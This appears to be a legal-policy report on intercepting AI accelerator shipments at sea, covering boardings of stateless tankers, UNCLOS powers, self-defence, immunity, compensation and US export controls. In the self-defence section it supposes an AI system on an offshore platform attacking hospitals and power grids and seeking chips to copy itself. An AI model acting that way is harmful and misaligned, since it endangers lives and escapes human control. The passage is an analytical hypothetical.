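The Soufia 1 case shows that little may follow a successful boarding. Spanish commandos used a helicopter and two small boats to board the empty tanker about 70 nautical miles off Oman, inside Oman's exclusive economic zone, where the right of visit still applies. The 24 crew members did not resist, according to The Straits Times' *EU naval force boards vessel in Indian Ocean*. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) reports that the EU mission checked the ship's papers, concluded that it had no flag, and then released it.

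Two weeks earlier, the mission in the Mediterranean had also found the Midag sailing under a false flag and let it go. A shipping database lists the tanker as falsely claiming Zimbabwe's flag, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026).

Part of the reason is that the Mediterranean mission has no designated port where it can hold a ship, as security researcher Gonzalo Saiz Erausquin explains in The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia's "shadow fleet" has no port*. It has to find an EU member willing to accept each ship and bear the costs. An internal EU document described the same problem after the mission, then still under the Libyan mandate, inspected the Aya 1 for weapons in July 2025. Any state planning to intercept chips would need to arrange a port first, because inspectors cannot empty a container ship at sea.

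### Does the right to visit include a right to seize?

The maritime lawyer Rodriguez (2026) points out in *How stateless vessels challenge maritime order under UNCLOS?* that UNCLOS does not specify what states may do with a stateless ship after the visit. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two competing views. Under the "Any State Theory", every state may exercise jurisdiction over a stateless ship, while the "Nexus State Theory" requires some link between the state and the ship, such as the nationality of the crew or real owner. The firm finds no settled consensus on powers beyond boarding and inspection.

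The legal scholar Norris argues in *International Law Studies* that international law does not stop any state from applying and enforcing its own law against stateless ships. He relies on the Lotus principle, named after a 1927 judgment, under which a state may generally act unless a rule forbids it. The rule that would usually forbid a seizure is the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction over its ships, and a stateless ship has no flag state. Norris also cites a recent US appeals court decision that used the principle.

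Defenders of the narrower view can point to the text. Article 110 describes a visit to check a ship's nationality, while Article 105 expressly allows any state to seize a pirate ship. If the drafters had wanted states to seize stateless ships too, they could have said so.

Under Article 104 of UNCLOS, a pirate ship can keep its nationality, so states need express permission to override its flag state's authority. They may not need it for a ship without a nationality. But the governments of the crew and cargo owners can still object on their behalf, so the case for seizing a stateless ship seems stronger than the case for punishing everyone aboard or keeping all the cargo.

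Fourteen North Sea and Baltic states declared in 2025 that stateless ships do not enjoy freedom of navigation under UNCLOS. Their position supports the broader view, though they stopped short of claiming that any state may confiscate such ships. The National Maritime Foundation's *Statelessness and Maritime Law Enforcement in International Law* examines the legal basis for the Indian coast guard's seizures of sanctioned tankers, including the Stellar Ruby.

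The United States has gone furthest in court. Tua, in *U.S. Boardings Neutralize Iranian Regime's Shadow Fleet*, reports that American forces boarded the Tifani in the Bay of Bengal in April 2026 and the Majestic X days later. The Justice Department began civil forfeiture proceedings, which are brought against property, so the government can win without convicting anyone. Federal agents later executed warrants for both tankers and about 4 million barrels of Iranian crude worth nearly $600 million. Tua, a US Army officer, presents the boardings as lawful but passes on a warning from James Kraska of the US Naval War College about the limits of the right of visit.

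The British case is a weaker precedent for boarding stateless ships. The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) describes the Smyrtos, which Royal Marines boarded in the English Channel, as Cameroon-flagged. If that registration was valid, Britain needed Cameroon's consent or a legal power other than the one that covers stateless ships. On 16 June a court ordered the captain held for trial on sanctions charges (The Maritime Executive, *UK Court Holds Captain of Shadow Fleet Tanker for Trial*). *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026) reports that more than five months after the boarding, the tanker was still anchored off southern England with over 113,000 tonnes of oil aboard.

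The Bella 1 is a harder case because its status changed during the chase. *The Shadow Fleet's New Flags Challenge Order at Sea* (2026), from the American research organization CNA, reports that the ship first claimed Guyana's flag, almost certainly falsely, and then registered in Russia while the US Coast Guard pursued it from the Caribbean to waters off Britain. Russia could argue that this was a real change of registry, which UNCLOS allows even during a voyage. The United States could reply that the ship was stateless when the pursuit began and could not gain protection by registering while it fled. CNA thinks an international court might have to decide the questions the case raises.

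Just Security, an online law journal, focused its assessment on the same ship. The United States had also seized two reportedly stateless tankers, the Sophia and the Olina, at about that time, but too little was known about them to judge them properly.

Shipowners responded to the boardings by finding a flag that would protect them. By the end of May 2026, 148 active ships of the Russian shadow fleet were sailing under Russia's own flag, and the KSE Institute concluded that stateless ships had almost disappeared from that fleet. Some remained, including the Midag and the Soufia 1. Someone smuggling AI hardware on a stateless ship could easily do the same if a powerful state were willing to register it. A government generally can't justify boarding a registered ship by pointing to its real owner, because peacetime law does not let it look behind a valid registration (Raina 2022, *A Unified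 Understanding of Ship Nationality in Peace and War*).

### A platform that declares itself sovereign

If someone built the barge that Del Complex invented, moored it beyond every continental shelf and declared it an independent state, the declaration would not make it one. UNCLOS forbids claims of sovereignty over the high seas. In 1978 a court in Cologne rejected a claim to statehood for Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast, partly because a man-made structure is not state territory.

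If the barge counts as a ship, it would have no nationality, and its operator's announcements would give a warship reasonable grounds to board and examine it. The officers might not have the authority to switch off the servers or tow the barge away. They would have it under the any-state view, provided their own country's law applied to the operation, but the nexus view would require a link such as an owner or technicians from their country.

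Boarding the barge would be harder to justify if it counted as an installation, because Article 110 refers to ships. A government could use the Lotus argument again, since no other state would have jurisdiction to defend. But the people aboard would keep their nationalities, so their home states could object to the boarding or help by enforcing their own laws against their nationals.

The barge's statelessness would not make deliveries to it easier to stop. A freighter registered in Liberia keeps its nationality when it supplies the barge, so a warship would still need Liberia's permission to board it on the way. The exception would be a supply boat that flew the barge's invented flag, because that boat would be stateless too.

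### The cargo taken between China and Iran

In November 2025, US special operations forces reportedly boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized and destroyed dual-use goods bound from China to Iran. Faucon and Seligman (2025) first reported the raid in The Wall Street Journal on 12 December, in *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China*. US officials told them the goods had uses in conventional weapons and were going to companies that buy for Iran's missile program. The US forces let the ship continue, according to Reuters' *US forcers ‘raided’ vessel heading from China to Iran in Indian Ocean* (2025).

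The report is plausible. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* recounts that two Iranian ships had brought 58 containers of sodium perchlorate, an ingredient for missile fuel, earlier in 2025. But the public evidence is thin and comes mainly from unnamed officials cited by the Journal. SOFREP, a military news site, treats the Reuters story as confirmation, although Reuters attributed its account to the Journal.

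SOFREP also notes that the ship's name, flag and owner were not disclosed. No official seems to have publicly stated a legal basis, and outsiders cannot work one out without knowing the flag. The flag state may have consented, or the ship may have been stateless. The United States might also point to the UN sanctions on Iran that Britain, France and Germany moved to restore in September 2025. These include a 2010 resolution on cargo inspections, but it also requires the flag state's consent for inspections on the high seas. China and Russia dispute that the sanctions are back in force.

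If the report is accurate, this is the closest known parallel to a seizure of accelerators at sea, since the goods were dual-use components on a commercial voyage. It suggests that a well-informed boarding party can sometimes remove a particular consignment without taking the ship to port, but it is much less useful for judging whether doing so was legal.

### Self-defense

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A valid claim of self-defense would not depend on the flag state's consent.

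The argument for stopping a shipment of accelerators in self-defence is strongest when an attack is already under way. Suppose an AI system on an offshore platform had disabled hospitals and power grids, people had died, and the platform's flag state would not act. Many governments accept that a cyberattack with effects like those of a bombing can be an armed attack. If a freighter was carrying chips that would let the system run many more copies of itself, stopping the freighter might be necessary to end the attack, and it would involve far less force than sinking the platform.

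The case for acting earlier is much weaker. The freighter in the running example is carrying chips to train a commercial model, and nobody has attacked anyone. Some governments claim a right to act just before an attack, but the traditional test, from an 1840s dispute over the steamer Caroline, allows this only when the need to act is immediate and leaves no other choice. Training a large model takes time after the chips arrive, so the government could still approach the flag state, the operator or the Security Council. A supporter of earlier action would answer that a dangerous model could be copied elsewhere within minutes of being finished, so the delivery is the last good opportunity to stop it. That risk is serious, but acting on it would stretch "armed attack" to cover a product that might never harm anybody.

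Forcibly boarding a freighter carrying AI hardware would wrong its flag state, which has not attacked anyone, unless self-defense excused the boarding. Courts have also demanded solid proof from states that claim self-defense. In the 2003 Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim that destroying Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf had been self-defense, partly because the evidence did not establish Iran's responsibility for the attacks on shipping that the United States cited.

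Governments must also expect others to copy a loose standard. On 14 November 2025, the month of the reported China–Iran raid, Iranian forces seized the Marshall Islands-flagged tanker Talara in the Strait of Hormuz. US Central Command's *Iranian Forces Illegally Seize Commercial Tanker in International Waters* (2025) condemned the boarding as illegal. If the United States claimed the right to stop any ship whose cargo threatened its security, it would find it harder to object when Iran claimed the same right.

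### Blockade

In an international armed conflict, the law of naval warfare gives a state powers it lacks in peacetime. It can declare a blockade of an enemy's coast and stop ships of every flag from entering or leaving. Even without a blockade, it can stop and search neutral merchant ships and capture contraband, meaning goods bound for the enemy that are useful in war. Raina notes that in wartime a state may also look behind a ship's registration. If an enemy state used an offshore cluster to plan attacks or guide weapons, the opposing state could make a strong argument that accelerators bound for the cluster were contraband, and it would not need consent from a flag state such as Panama or Liberia to board the ship carrying them.

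All of this applies only in wartime. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the blockade of another state's ports or coasts, so a government that declared one in peacetime could be the aggressor. A private company's platform also has no enemy coast to blockade. And a blockade is poorly suited to controlling chips, because it must apply impartially to ships of all states and normally stops all traffic, including ships with no servers aboard.

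During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States announced a more selective measure, a "quarantine" on offensive weapons bound for Cuba. It avoided the word "blockade" and obtained the support of the Organization of American States. On 26 October sailors boarded the Marucla, a Lebanese-registered freighter under Soviet charter, found no banned weapons and let it proceed.

A group of states could imitate the 1962 quarantine of Cuba by announcing a quarantine on accelerators bound for one named platform. The objection raised in 1962 would still apply, since the UN Charter does not let regional organizations take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization. The United States argued that a recommendation by the Organization of American States did not count as enforcement action, but many lawyers were unconvinced. The quarantine also ended through a political settlement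 between two nuclear powers, so it is a poor guide to what a court would accept.

### Warships and government ships

Articles 95 and 96 of UNCLOS give complete immunity on the high seas to warships and to ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for government non-commercial service. No other state may board them without permission, even on suspicion of a crime. The two Security Council resolutions compared above preserve this immunity, and the American ship-boarding agreements exclude government ships. Self-defense and war are the main exceptions, since a warship taking part in an attack can be a lawful target.

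A government that wanted its own offshore cluster could therefore protect deliveries by carrying the accelerators on a naval supply ship. The cluster itself could be immune if it counted as a ship, flew the state's flag and did only government work, such as military research. This immunity would apply even if other governments considered the research dangerous.

State ownership alone does not make a vessel immune, because it must be used "only" on "non-commercial" government service. If a state-owned company sold computing time to customers, that would be a commercial service, and its barge would have the same protection as a private one. An ordinary freighter delivering chips to a naval cluster under a commercial contract would probably not be immune either, since a government does not turn a merchant ship into a government ship by hiring it for one delivery. The state might still declare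 that the ship was on government service. A boarding officer would have little means of disproving this at sea, and a mistake would mean boarding another state's official vessel.

Immunity would be hardest to decide for ships with mixed uses. A barge might train military models during the week and rent out spare capacity at weekends. Read literally, Article 96 would deny the barge immunity, because it covers only ships used solely for non-commercial service. But the evidence of commercial use would be in customer contracts and server logs, which a foreign navy could hardly inspect without first boarding the ship. If the platform counted as an installation, Article 96 would not apply directly, though the owning state could still claim immunity for its property under the general law on state immunity.

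## Force, seizure, prosecution and compensation after a boarding

The power to search a ship does not include the power to keep its cargo, as Spain found with the So San. In *Limits on the Use of Force in Maritime Operations*, Allen treats what to do with discovered cargo, and with the ship's owner and crew, as a legal issue separate from the right to board. A search usually delays a ship by some hours, but a seizure takes somebody's property and may lead to a criminal trial, so a flag state that readily permits searches may want to decide on seizures itself.

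### From the find to the courtroom

Once the American boarding party finds the centrifuge parts on the Marshall Islands freighter, the agreement published by the U.S. Department of State requires the Americans to report the result promptly. They need further permission to detain the ship, the goods or the people aboard. If the Marshall Islands refuses, the agreement gives the Americans no power to keep anything, so they would have to record what they saw and leave.

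The ship then has to go to port. The flag state can order the master to sail there or let the Americans escort the ship, but the port state must also agree to receive it. The choice of port may determine which prosecutors get the case. Port officials unload and list the cargo, keep documents and samples as evidence, and identify suspects among the people aboard. The governments agree on a court, and the law of the state that takes the case determines whether that state keeps or returns the goods.

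The flag state has the first claim to jurisdiction under both kinds of instrument, but the terms differ. The table compares the Marshall Islands agreement with the *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Cyprus* (2005) and with Article 8bis of the SUA Convention, as printed in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005).

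| | Marshall Islands | Cyprus | SUA Article 8bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has jurisdiction over a detained ship, its cargo and the people aboard | Flag state has the "primary right" | "Rests with the flag State" | Flag state has the right to exercise it |
| Can another state take the case? | Yes, if the flag state waives its right | Yes, if the flag state consents | Yes, if the flag state consents and the other state has jurisdiction under Article 6 |
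| Deadline for reporting results | Promptly | Promptly, and within ten days | Promptly |

Both bilateral agreements let the flag state, where its law permits, waive jurisdiction orally and confirm the waiver in writing afterwards. This suits a small flag state that does not want to try a distant smuggling case. Flag states have often given such waivers in drug cases, and American courts have then tried the crews.

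The condition in Article 8bis makes a transfer harder. Article 6 gives jurisdiction to the state where the offence took place and the offender's state of nationality, among others. The United States would have no obvious jurisdiction over a Malaysian broker who arranged a shipment to Iran on a Greek ship, unless he was found there. Any party that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Article 5bis also requires parties to be able to penalize a company if one of its managers commits an offence in that role.

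Without the flag state's express permission or another agreement, Article 8bis allows further measures only to relieve an imminent danger to life. Officers who found leaking nerve gas could use this exception, but it is hard to see how a crate of servers would qualify.

### How much force

The leading case on force at sea concerned the Saiga, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. On 27 October 1997 it supplied diesel fuel to three fishing vessels about 22 nautical miles from a Guinean island. By the next morning, according to the ship's log, it had left Guinea's exclusive economic zone. A Guinean patrol boat attacked it that morning, firing live ammunition without any warning signal. The Guineans met no resistance on board, but they fired indiscriminately on deck and shot at the engine to stop it, severely injuring two people.

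In M/V Saiga (No. 2), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled that officers must avoid force as far as possible, and that any force they do use must be reasonable and necessary in the circumstances (*Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999*). The Saiga was heavily laden and could make only 10 knots, so the Guineans could have boarded it without much difficulty. The full judgment also describes the normal sequence for stopping a ship, in which the pursuer signals first and may then fire across the bows. It may use force against the ship only as a last resort, after a further warning and with every effort to avoid endangering life.

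Article 8bis(9) lets officers use force only to protect themselves and the people aboard, or when somebody obstructs them. The force must be the minimum that is necessary and reasonable. The State Department's analysis in the U.S. Senate document traces this wording to the Fish Stocks Agreement, so the same limits apply to searches for nuclear material and inspections of fishing vessels. The Marshall Islands agreement sets similar limits and allows boarding teams to carry arms. The Cyprus agreement also requires any use of force to be reported immediately.

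Whether force is "reasonable in the circumstances" can depend on the cargo. If a ship carrying nerve gas to terrorists refused to stop, a warship might be justified in disabling its engine. Accelerators harm nobody during the voyage, so shooting at a freighter carrying them would be hard to defend if a warship could follow it instead.

The tribunal also held that Guinea had no right to enforce its customs law throughout its exclusive economic zone, so the arrest, the master's conviction and the confiscation of the cargo were unlawful. Article 60 of UNCLOS makes an exception for artificial islands and installations, over which the coastal state has customs jurisdiction. A coastal state could probably use this jurisdiction against servers delivered to an installation moored in its zone.

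### Holding the crew

In June 2002, a French warship off Cape Verde intercepted the Winner, a Cambodian-flagged freighter suspected of carrying cocaine. Cambodia had agreed to the operation in a diplomatic note. French forces confined the crew aboard under guard for 13 days while a tug towed the ship to Brest.

In Medvedyev and Others v. France (2010), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to seven that the confinement had violated the crew's right to liberty. It found that Cambodia's note referred to the ship and did not clearly cover the people on it, and that the crew could not reasonably have foreseen that such an arrangement would let France detain them. But the court accepted, by nine votes to eight, that the crew had to wait until they reached France to see a judge, because the ship was far away and slow. In 2011, France passed a law that brings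 a judge into such detentions while the ship is still at sea.

The judgment does not bind the United States, but it matters for most European navies. Consent improvised over the telephone could easily leave out the crew, as Cambodia's did. Article 8bis(6) avoids this problem because it lets the flag state authorize the detention of "persons on board" as well as the ship and cargo. Foreseeability would still be in question, because a sailor on a freighter full of sealed containers has little reason to expect that delivering servers could get him arrested. A navy would be wise to treat most of the crew as witnesses and send them home from the first port.

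### Three seizures

In January 2009 the US Navy stopped the Monchegorsk in the Red Sea. Iran's state shipping line had chartered the Cyprus-flagged ship to carry cargo to Syria. The Navy apparently searched the ship with consent, though it is unclear whether Washington used its 2005 agreement with Cyprus. The Americans found weapons-related goods, but Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said they had no authority to seize them. Cyprus then brought the ship into Limassol, where it had authority as both flag state and port state. A UN committee found that the shipment violated Security Council Resolution 1747, which banned Iranian arms exports.

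Cyprus unloaded 98 containers, many holding gunpowder and other propellants, and stacked them in the open at a naval base near Mari. It did not accept foreign offers to help dispose of them, apparently to avoid offending Syria and Iran. On 11 July 2011, after almost two and a half years in storage, the cargo exploded. The blast killed 13 people and wrecked the island's largest power station. A court later convicted a former defence minister of manslaughter.

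Panama could search the North Korean freighter Chong Chon Gang in July 2013 without its flag state's permission because the ship had come from Cuba to use the Panama Canal. Officials were looking for drugs but found two MiG-21 fighter aircraft, 15 aircraft engines and parts of missile systems under more than 200,000 sacks of sugar. Cuba said the weapons were obsolete and that North Korea would repair and return them, but UN sanctions still banned the transfer.

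Panama kept the weapons and fined the ship for failing to declare them. After receiving about $693,000, it let the freighter leave in February 2014 with most of the crew. A trial judge acquitted the captain and two other officers that June. Although Panama had strong evidence and full control of the ship, prosecuting the crew proved harder than keeping the cargo.

Indonesia detained the Wise Honest, a North Korean bulk carrier with about 25,000 tonnes of coal, in April 2018. American prosecutors obtained a seizure warrant from a federal court in New York that July. Their case rested on US sanctions law because the ship's operators had paid more than $750,000 through American banks for its upkeep. On 9 May 2019 the prosecutors filed for civil forfeiture, and two days later the ship arrived in American Samoa. The parents of Otto Warmbier, an American student who died after imprisonment in North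 Korea, filed a claim to the ship. The US Marshals sold it, and the court entered a final judgment of forfeiture in October 2019. Separate Indonesian proceedings had dealt with the coal.

All three seizures depended on a port willing to take the ship, and UN sanctions had already made each cargo unlawful. The method used against the Wise Honest seems the easiest to adapt, because it relied on bank payments and needed no boarding on the high seas. An operator buying accelerators for an offshore platform will probably have to pay through a bank too.

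### When the suspicion was wrong

The compensation rules agree that an innocent shipowner deserves something, but they provide different ways of getting it.

| Rule | When a claim arises | How it is decided |
|---|---|---|
| UNCLOS Article 110(3) | The suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it | The article does not say |
| SUA Article 8bis(10) | As under UNCLOS, or the measures were unlawful or went further than reasonably required | Each state must provide "effective recourse" |
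| Marshall Islands agreement | Loss from an operation, including undue delay, unless the ship did something to justify the measures | Law of the state that carried out the operation, consistently with international law |
| Cyprus agreement | Damage or loss from an operation | Law of the state that receives the claim, and international law |

Article 110(3) is generous to shipowners because they are owed compensation if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, even if it was reasonable and the boarding officers were not careless. But the paragraph is part of the rules on the right of visit, and it is less clear that it covers a boarding by consent. Article 8bis(10) provides for compensation after consensual boardings under the protocol. Under the same article, a flag state does not become liable merely by authorizing a boarding.

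Collecting the money from the United States could be difficult. The State Department reads "effective recourse" as leaving the remedy and the forum to each government. It points to US Navy and Coast Guard procedures in which officials, not judges, consider claims for damaged property. An accelerator stored safely in a warehouse is not damaged in the ordinary sense, even if its price has fallen. The flag state could not insist on arbitration under the convention either, because the United States opted out of that clause for disputes about the protocol in its declaration to the IMO.

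Between parties to UNCLOS, the Saiga case is more encouraging for shipowners. ITLOS's *Tribunal Awards US $2,123,357 as Compensation for Arrest and Detention of Vessel* (1999) reports that Guinea owed this sum plus interest. The tribunal treated the ship, its cargo and everyone aboard as a single unit for which the flag state could claim, whatever their nationalities. Liberia could therefore claim for a Singaporean company whose servers were on a Liberian-flagged ship.

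The tribunal ruled on the Saiga's arrest twenty months after it happened. It had ordered the tanker's release much earlier, in December 1997, against a bond of $400,000, but Guinea held the ship until 28 February 1998. The fast procedure used for the release order covers mainly fishing and pollution cases, so the owner of a freighter detained over computer chips probably could not use it.

### A mistaken seizure of accelerators

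Suppose a navy boards a freighter with the flag state's permission because it suspects that the accelerators aboard are going to a weapons laboratory. The flag state authorizes detention. Ninety days later, investigators establish that the buyer is an ordinary cloud company with a data center on land. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic:

- The cargo is 4,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, worth $120 million.
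- The accelerators lose 30 percent of their original value in a year, at a steady rate.
- The freighter itself loses ten days, at $40,000 a day, before it can leave without them.

The $120 million of accelerators lose 30% of their value in a year, or about $98,600 a day. Over 90 days, that costs the owner roughly $8.9 million. Adding $400,000 for the ship gives a claim of about $9.3 million, more than four times the Saiga award before interest and inflation. Other customers whose containers arrived late might have claims too.

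The claim depends heavily on how fast the chips are assumed to lose value. At 15 percent a year it would be about $4.8 million, and at 50 percent about $15.2 million. The owner might prefer to claim lost rental income. At $2 per chip per hour, 4,000 accelerators would have earned about $17.3 million in ninety days, before electricity and other costs. The owner could not fairly claim both in full, because part of the rent covers the chips' loss of value.

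A false cargo declaration might defeat the claim for compensation. If the manifest described the servers as furniture, the government would argue that the ship had done something to justify the suspicion. The cloud company could reply that the carrier made the false entry, but compensation depends on the ship's conduct, and the rules give an innocent cargo owner no separate protection.

A $9 million bill would be minor for the US Treasury, but it could deter a small coast guard. The flag state might also have to contribute. If its instructions kept the cargo in storage for three months, the boarding state could fairly argue that the flag state was responsible for part of the loss.

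### Storage, testing and disposal

Unlike the Monchegorsk's gunpowder, accelerators can sit safely in a dry warehouse for years, which makes it easy for officials to postpone a decision. At the rate assumed above, a cargo held as long as the one in Cyprus would lose almost three-quarters of its value. It would also tempt thieves, since the accelerators in a single eight-chip server would be worth $240,000 and many buyers would not ask where they came from.

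None of the boarding instruments designates a custodian for seized goods. Under the Marshall Islands agreement, the state with jurisdiction disposes of them according to its own law, but the Marshall Islands is unlikely to have a secure warehouse near the port where the ship ends up. The port state's customs service would probably store the servers at first. Someone would have to agree to pay for guards and insurance, preferably before the ship arrived.

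Testing the servers would require the manufacturer's help and would not establish where they were going. Customs officers could count crates and record serial numbers, and the manufacturer could match these to its sales records. Technicians could switch on a sample to confirm that the chips match their labels, and check for altered firmware before anyone used them again.

If a court orders forfeiture, the government's options are all imperfect. It could destroy the chips, but that would waste $120 million of equipment that is lawful almost everywhere. It could give them to a public laboratory, which would keep them off the market, but the government would profit directly from its own seizure. It could also auction them, as the Marshals did with the Wise Honest, but a front company for the same offshore operator might bid. The government would need to vet buyers and restrict resale, and both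 would lower the price.

The Marshall Islands agreement also allows the state with jurisdiction to share forfeited goods or the proceeds of their sale with its partner, generally according to how much the partner helped. The clause would rarely matter for centrifuge parts, which nobody can sell openly. Accelerators are easier to resell, so the clause could give both governments a financial reason to seize shipments on weak evidence.

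A quick sale could limit the damage from a mistaken seizure. If a court let officials sell the servers to an approved buyer after 30 days and held the money until the case ended, the loss of value in the example would fall from $8.9 million to about $3 million. The owner would get cash instead of ageing hardware. This works only if replacements are available. A company that has waited a year for its chips may need those particular machines, so the judge should hear the owner before approving a sale.

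## What law would make AI hardware contraband

In peacetime, goods are contraband when a law forbids trading or carrying them. UN sanctions had banned the cargoes of the Monchegorsk, the Chong Chon Gang and the Wise Honest before anyone stopped those ships. No law banned the So San's missiles, and after the Spanish boarding Washington let the ship take them on to Yemen. A boarding party that found several thousand accelerators bound for an offshore platform would likewise have little legal basis for seizing them.

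### Prohibition first, boarding later

The governments that wrote the weapons regimes of 2003 to 2005 could build on older rules about what nobody may supply.

| Instrument | In force | Rule on transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970 | Nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state without safeguards |
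| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | No party may transfer biological weapons to anyone or help anyone to acquire them |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | No party may transfer chemical weapons to anyone. Trade in listed chemicals is restricted |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | Every state must outlaw such weapons in private hands and control exports of related goods |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most useful precedent for computing hardware because many dangerous chemicals, like computing hardware, also have ordinary uses. The convention sorts these chemicals into three lists. Parties may send the most dangerous ones only to other parties, for a few purposes such as medical research, and must give 30 days' notice. Since 2000 the convention has also barred parties from sending chemicals on the second list to non-parties. The third list covers chemicals that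 industry uses in bulk, and non-parties can still buy these if they certify the end use.

The three treaties bind states, but A. Q. Khan's network worked through private dealers. In April 2004, six months after the interception of the BBC China, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 to close this gap. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution binds every UN member, including those that never joined the treaties. States must prohibit private groups from making, acquiring, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also maintain border controls and controls on exports, transit and end users.

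Resolution 1540 gives no power to board foreign ships. It calls on states to cooperate against trafficking, but only in ways consistent with international law. Its definition of "related materials" resembles the one in the Bahamas boarding agreement, so a lawyer could again argue that the definition covers accelerators. Even then, the resolution would require only appropriate controls on them and would not make it unlawful to supply a data center that has nothing to do with weapons.

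Anyone who wanted a protocol for accelerators similar to the 2005 protocol to the SUA Convention would first have to settle whether accelerators should be legal. States did not have to argue about the legality of nerve gas when they adopted the 2005 protocol.

### What US export controls cover

National export law, especially that of the United States, comes closest to prohibiting accelerators. Since 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licenses to send advanced accelerators to China and some other countries. The requirement also applies when companies with a parent in China buy through subsidiaries abroad. In May 2025 the department abandoned a broader rule that would have required licenses for most of the world. On 17 November 2026 it announced new restrictions on shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand,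 according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

These rules apply well beyond American territory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the phrase "the law follows the goods" to describe this. A foreign reseller who breaks the rules is liable. BIS can impose a fine without another government's help, but putting the reseller on trial requires an indictment and usually extradition. The chipmaker is responsible for what resellers do only if it knows of a planned diversion. However, it may not deliberately avoid finding out, and it must ask questions when it sees warning signs.

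The amount of hardware that escapes these controls is disputed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In October 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of accelerators, called the diversion found by authorities and journalists "insignificant", according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Both claims could be true if most smuggling goes undetected. Even the lower estimate is more than twelve times the 8,000 H100s that a 10 MW platform could run.

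### Delivery to a ship or platform

Section 744.7 of the US Export Administration Regulations covers goods sent to a foreign ship in port, including one under construction. An exporter needs no license if the same goods could be sent without one to the country where the ship is located, the country where the ship is registered, and the country that controls or charters it. So if a Korean yard fitted American accelerators into a Panamanian platform chartered to a Chinese company, the charter alone would trigger the license requirement.

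The section refers to ships in port, so it does not clearly cover a delivery in mid-ocean. The regulations also define a re-export as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and the high seas are not a country. BIS would probably look at the platform's flag and owner instead. It could also prosecute an exporter who named Singapore as the destination while knowing the chips were going to the platform, because that would be a false statement. The table below is an interpretation of the rules that no published case seems to have tested.

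| Platform on the high seas | Would the delivery need a US license? |
|---|---|
| Flies China's flag | Almost certainly |
| Flies Panama's flag, owned by a company with a Chinese parent | Almost certainly |
| Flies Panama's flag, owned by a Swiss company with no Chinese parent or customer | Probably not |
| Flies no flag, owned by a Swiss company | Unclear, since only the owner's nationality is left to go by |

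A freighter could carry chips to a Swiss-owned, Panamanian-flagged platform without violating US export law, even if the platform trained models that alarmed every government. The controls exist mainly to keep chips from China and a few other states, and they don't depend on whether a data center is licensed to operate.

### The Chip Security Act and allied controls

Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require chipmakers to verify the location of advanced chips and to tell the government if they suspect prohibited users have them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a company could comply through inspections, written attestations or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "potentially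 infeasible" in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could comply.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill already contained it, but two days later Newsroom America described it as under consideration for inclusion. Support had grown after reports about Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under criminal investigation in the United States for alleged smuggling. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes an advocate of AI safety legislation who estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

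Location signals would help more after delivery than during the voyage. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, though a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, since any link can add delay. An accelerator moved from its declared data center in, say, Johor to a distant platform would fail the check, and that failure would be a warning. But Avellar and Grunewald note that the method provides little information during shipping and warehousing, when the chips are switched off. An operator could also keep them offline once they arrive.

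The act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip, Infobae reports. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced processors to have a license to operate. Each processor would have to check its license before connecting. His proposal would come closer to a ban on unlicensed computing than anything now before Congress. If it worked, an operator would gain little by getting unlicensed chips past a navy. It would not affect chips already sold or chips made elsewhere.

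Allied controls are patchy. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports of some chipmaking machines, and the Match Act, another bill before Congress, would press them to go further. But a freighter would not carry those machines to an offshore platform. The European Union added advanced computing chips to its dual-use list in 2025. Malaysia went further on transit that July by requiring 30 days' notice before anyone exports, transships or moves American high-performance AI chips through the country. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international group for dual-use controls, is a poor forum for agreeing on a common rule because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

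### Why an export violation does not open a foreign ship

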